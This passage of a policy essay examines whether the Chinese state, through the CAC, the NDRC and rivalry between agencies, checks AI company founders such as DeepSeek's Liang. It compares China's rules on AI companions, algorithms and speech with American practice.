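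The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that officials object to the same conduct as shareholders, boards and courts would, which is true only some of the time. Shareholders don't set a high standard, though. If a drug company paid DeepSeek to recommend its painkillers, DeepSeek's investors might approve.

### Applying the four conditions

Suppose again that a founder has trained his chatbot to recommend painkillers from his own pharmacies. Would the CAC be an outside check on him?

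The state is largely independent of a lab's founder, although companies like his helped write the national standard that it applies. It could also find out if he had made his model mildly favor one brand, but its officials would have to suspect something first, since the filing tests could easily miss such a preference.

Its power to stop him is beyond doubt, and it has milder options than closing the company down.

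The CAC does worst on answerability. Zhang explains that Chinese officials depend on their superiors for their careers, so regulators pay close attention to what the leadership wants. The central government also expects courts to follow its policies. Zhang cites a saying among Chinese lawyers that the law settles small cases and politics settles major ones. A user who bought the wrong painkiller can complain to the CAC, and a diligent official might act, especially after bad publicity. If he ignores the complaint, the user cannot remove him or his superiors.

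### How officials make the rules

Officials can still serve people who have no power to dismiss them. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from the way they write rules. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- An outside event creates a problem, as the release of ChatGPT did.
- Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand the problem and which solutions are off limits.
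- Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over what to do.
- Ministries and Party bodies turn some of the ideas into rules.

Ideas can move both ways between the layers. Face-swap videos, for example, led officials to consider the threat of deepfakes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Tencent then popularised a milder term, "deep synthesis", which entered the title of the rules. Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two layers, and he saw no sign that Xi was managing the details. But he wrote in 2023, before DeepSeek's success made AI a matter of national prestige, so the leadership may be more involved now.

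The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms show how this process can help ordinary people. The Party originally worried that ByteDance's automated feeds would weaken its control of the news. Meanwhile, journalists and academics were documenting how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous working conditions. The final rules included protections for such workers, barred excessive price discrimination and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Nobody could vote on these rules, but they addressed a real public complaint.

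Party leaders have their own reason to care about such complaints, because widespread discontent could threaten their rule. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the Party is increasingly worried about people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as about the losses themselves.

Officials also revise draft rules. The first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which is practically impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu quietly lobbied, and the CAC softened the final version.

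The recent rules on AI companions, chatbots designed for long emotional relationships, changed in both directions between the draft and the final text. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft, and Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* translates the final text.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
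|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that imitate a person and interact emotionally | Only those with sustained emotional interaction |
| User threatens self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The company must offer help and call an emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Needs each user's consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Children | Need a guardian's permission for a companion | May not have virtual partners or relatives at all |
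| Penalties | Mainly warnings and orders to correct | Also fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to soften the consent requirement, because almost all the companies train their models on conversations. The companies seem to have secured the change that mattered most to their business, while children got more protection than in the draft.

*Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that these rules had an immediate effect. Alibaba closed its companion feature on 15 July, the day the rules came into force, and Tencent had closed its own two weeks earlier. ByteDance gave Doubao's roughly 345 million monthly users three months to move their data to another of its apps. Some people mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The rules don't ban companions for adults, so Alibaba and Tencent went further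 than they had to. Age checks at ByteDance's remaining companion app are weak, so some children probably still get through.

Sheehan also thinks the regulators have become more competent. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, company staff had to explain the technology with metaphors. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that years of such meetings have made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

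No Western regulator has humbled a founder as Beijing humbled Ma. The nearest American case may be from 2018, when the Securities and Exchange Commission made Elon Musk give up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years and pay $20 million over tweets about taking the company private, though he stayed on as chief executive. Beijing's record is stronger evidence than Washington's that a state can stop a very rich man. But Beijing could act so quickly partly because no court was likely to block it, which also makes it easy for officials to stop a founder for bad reasons.

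### An overseer with a stake in the industry

Zhang's main objection is that the Chinese state not only regulates AI companies but also makes industrial policy for them, invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. Because the state has so much at stake in the industry's success, she argues, it is not strongly committed to strict regulation, and American limits on chip sales weaken that commitment further. In her view, the 2023 rules gave the public little protection and served mainly to show investors that the government supported the industry.

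Sheehan, by contrast, calls China's AI rules the most burdensome in the world. After the 2023 rules came out, some companies waited months for approval, and others switched from generative AI to industrial applications. The two accounts are compatible because Zhang describes a state that is strict about information and lenient about most other things, and the burdens Sheehan describes come mostly from the information rules.

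Zhang's judgement on public protection is somewhat out of date, because she made it in early 2024, before the rules on labelling and AI companions. But she also expected officials to act decisively once a danger became obvious, and the companion rules fit that prediction. Before the CAC drafted them, Chinese policy experts often cited an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A hidden slant in a chatbot is much less likely to become obvious in this way.

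Enforcement also comes in waves. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises Zhang's view that officials give an industry room to grow, suddenly become strict, then relax again. The Carnegie Endowment links these waves to national confidence, with officials tightening control when China's technology and economy look strong and loosening it when they look weak. On either account, the timing depends more on national conditions than on what a founder does. A founder who misused his model in mid-2023, when youth unemployment reached 21.3% and officials badly wanted AI companies to succeed, would probably have had less to fear than one who did the same in 2021.

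The state's investments give many officials an interest in the industry's growth. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments set up an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year, and the national AI plan of 2017 steered this system towards AI.

The state's purchases of AI are more troubling. In *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute based on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese police, courts and prisons were adopting AI, and that the government was pressing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences. The state is also backing models that monitor communications in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial developers have little reason to build good models for such small markets.

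Ryan and colleagues single out iFlyTek as a major supplier of language models to the justice system. iFlyTek sells to the state but also needs its approval to run a public chatbot. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software, mainly to smaller companies and other organisations that have to comply with the content rules. These sales earn back some of the money that the rules cost the three companies as developers.

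State-owned companies and local governments have rushed to use DeepSeek's models, but they can download these for free, so it is unclear how much Liang earns from their use.

A government that buys AI may also have a reason to inspect it. A police department would want to know if its software secretly served the man who made it. But this self-interest would give the department no reason to object to a fault that hurt only the people under surveillance.

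### Rivalry between agencies

Nobody outside the Party can replace the CAC's leaders if they misuse their power, but other agencies may be able to push back. Sheehan describes Chinese ministries as "fractious", each promoting its own policies. The CAC usually drafts the AI rules, then brings in other ministries as co-signatories to win their support. According to Zhang, the final text of a Chinese law is often a compromise between departments with conflicting aims.

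The planning ministry, the NDRC, gained influence over AI policy as the economy weakened after 2022. The Carnegie Endowment links its rise to a new requirement to assess how proposed regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. The NDRC's influence limits the CAC in a way close to what Madison wanted, since the NDRC has both the means to resist and ambitions of its own.

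However, the NDRC's goal is growth. It has reason to object if the CAC's tests hold back the industry, but little reason to if the CAC ignores a user's complaint or demands kinder answers about a particular official. The market regulator, which handles competition and consumer protection, might take up some complaints about a founder, but no Chinese agency gains influence by defending criticism of the government.

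Rivalry between agencies also doesn't constrain Xi, because no agency will openly contradict him. Madison saw this kind of rivalry as an extra precaution and relied mainly on voters to control the government, but China's national leaders don't answer to voters.

### Six kinds of decision

The answer may depend on the decision. In the table, "constrained" means the state stops a founder from doing certain things, "redirected" means it makes him do what it wants, and "reinforced" means it helps him do what he wanted anyway. Only a constraint is a check. When the state redirects a founder, it acts as another controller above him.

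| Decision | Effect of the Chinese state | How | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Redirected | Models must answer permitted questions acceptably | Left to the founder, except in federal contracts |
| Foreign sales | Constrained, but also reinforced | Export controls; diplomatic support | Constrained by export controls and security orders |
| Capital | Foreign money constrained; founder's control reinforced | Investment limits; state money without votes | Mostly left to the founder, with disclosure to public investors |
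| Research direction | Mostly left to the founder | Encouragement, some pressure over chips | Left to the founder |
| Dangerous capabilities | Mostly left to the founder | Non-binding guidance, company policies | Mostly left to the founder, with some reporting duties |
| Use against citizens | Reinforced | The state is the customer | Disputed, because a company can refuse and sue |

Foreign governments can also limit a Chinese founder's sales. In late July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, from their systems. It made the order public in October, according to the Associated Press report *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that the department's concerns included DeepSeek's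 servers in China and the risk that the Chinese authorities could get sensitive data. Beijing defended DeepSeek, but its power over Liang was one reason he lost these customers.

In research, the state has mostly encouraged what Liang wanted to do. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that government support played a substantial role in China's open-weight models but is not guaranteed to last. The state is also starting to set some limits. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, measures issued in March 2026 require organisations to set up ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review.

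China and the United States regulate dangerous AI capabilities more similarly than their politics would suggest. Neither requires a founder to get a licence before training a model that could find and exploit software flaws. The Trump administration seemed to oppose restrictions on AI developers until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models thirty days before release. California and the European Union go further than this programme or China's guidance, with binding rules on assessing the gravest risks.

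The sharpest contrast is over political speech, because an American founder can offer the public a chatbot that criticises the president.

The table has no row for the painkillers. Both countries mostly let founders decide whether to favour their own businesses, unless doing so breaks consumer or competition law and someone notices the breach.

### When the founder and the state agree

Suppose a provincial police department wants software that scans group chats and flags anyone who seems to be planning a protest, and a founder wants the contract. If he has voting control, no shareholder can stop him, and the regulator belongs to the same state as the police. An engineer might object, but the Party branch is unlikely to take her side. When the founder and the state agree, neither checks the other, and his voting control makes agreement easier because officials have only one person to persuade.

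Voting control also makes it easier for a founder to refuse work for the state, as it may have done for Anthropic's leaders in their dispute with the Pentagon. No Chinese AI founder is publicly known to have refused such work, though one who did would be unlikely to publicize it. Refusing might not achieve much anyway, because the police could download an open-weight model and adapt it themselves.

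A founder and the state may also agree to keep quiet. After a data leak, users want the facts published, but the founder wants to avoid embarrassment, and officials may want to avoid public alarm or hide how little they knew.

Safeguards are easier to introduce when Liang and the Chinese government share an aim, such as preventing a DeepSeek model from helping criminals break into Chinese banks. But if they misjudge the same risk, nobody in the arrangement has both a reason to object and the power to do so.

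### What users, citizens and foreigners gain

Chatbot users in China gain the most from state oversight. They get labels on AI-generated content, limits on companions designed to make them dependent, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They also get the official account of Chinese politics and can't opt out of it. Singer and Sheehan point out that California's law on companion chatbots has a similar reminder after three hours but also lets users sue for damages. Enforcement of the Chinese companion rules depends mainly on the CAC, so users rely largely on officials choosing to act.

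Whether state control of AI helps or harms a Chinese citizen depends on who he is. A courier may benefit from the rules on scheduling algorithms even if he never uses a chatbot. A defendant's judge may receive a sentence recommendation from a language model, which Ryan and colleagues warn could make it harder for the defendant's lawyer to appeal. A Uyghur speaker mostly faces closer surveillance. None of them can vote out the officials who made these decisions.

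Foreigners get cheap, capable models. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites one count in which Chinese models processed more than half of the text that people and companies put through AI models worldwide in February 2026. The title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* indicates that the political restrictions have not put foreign users off.

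However, China's protections mostly don't extend to users abroad. The companion rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't protect a teenager in Jakarta. The political restrictions spread abroad more easily. Wang cites a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen that repeated Beijing's preferred views on China. It also softened criticism of Uganda's own government, though the developers who adapted the model may be responsible for that.

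A foreign user has some protection that a Chinese user lacks, because her own country's authorities are independent of Liang and the Party. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the American company behind the companion app Replika €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages. The authority could also fine a Chinese company that served Italian users on the same grounds.
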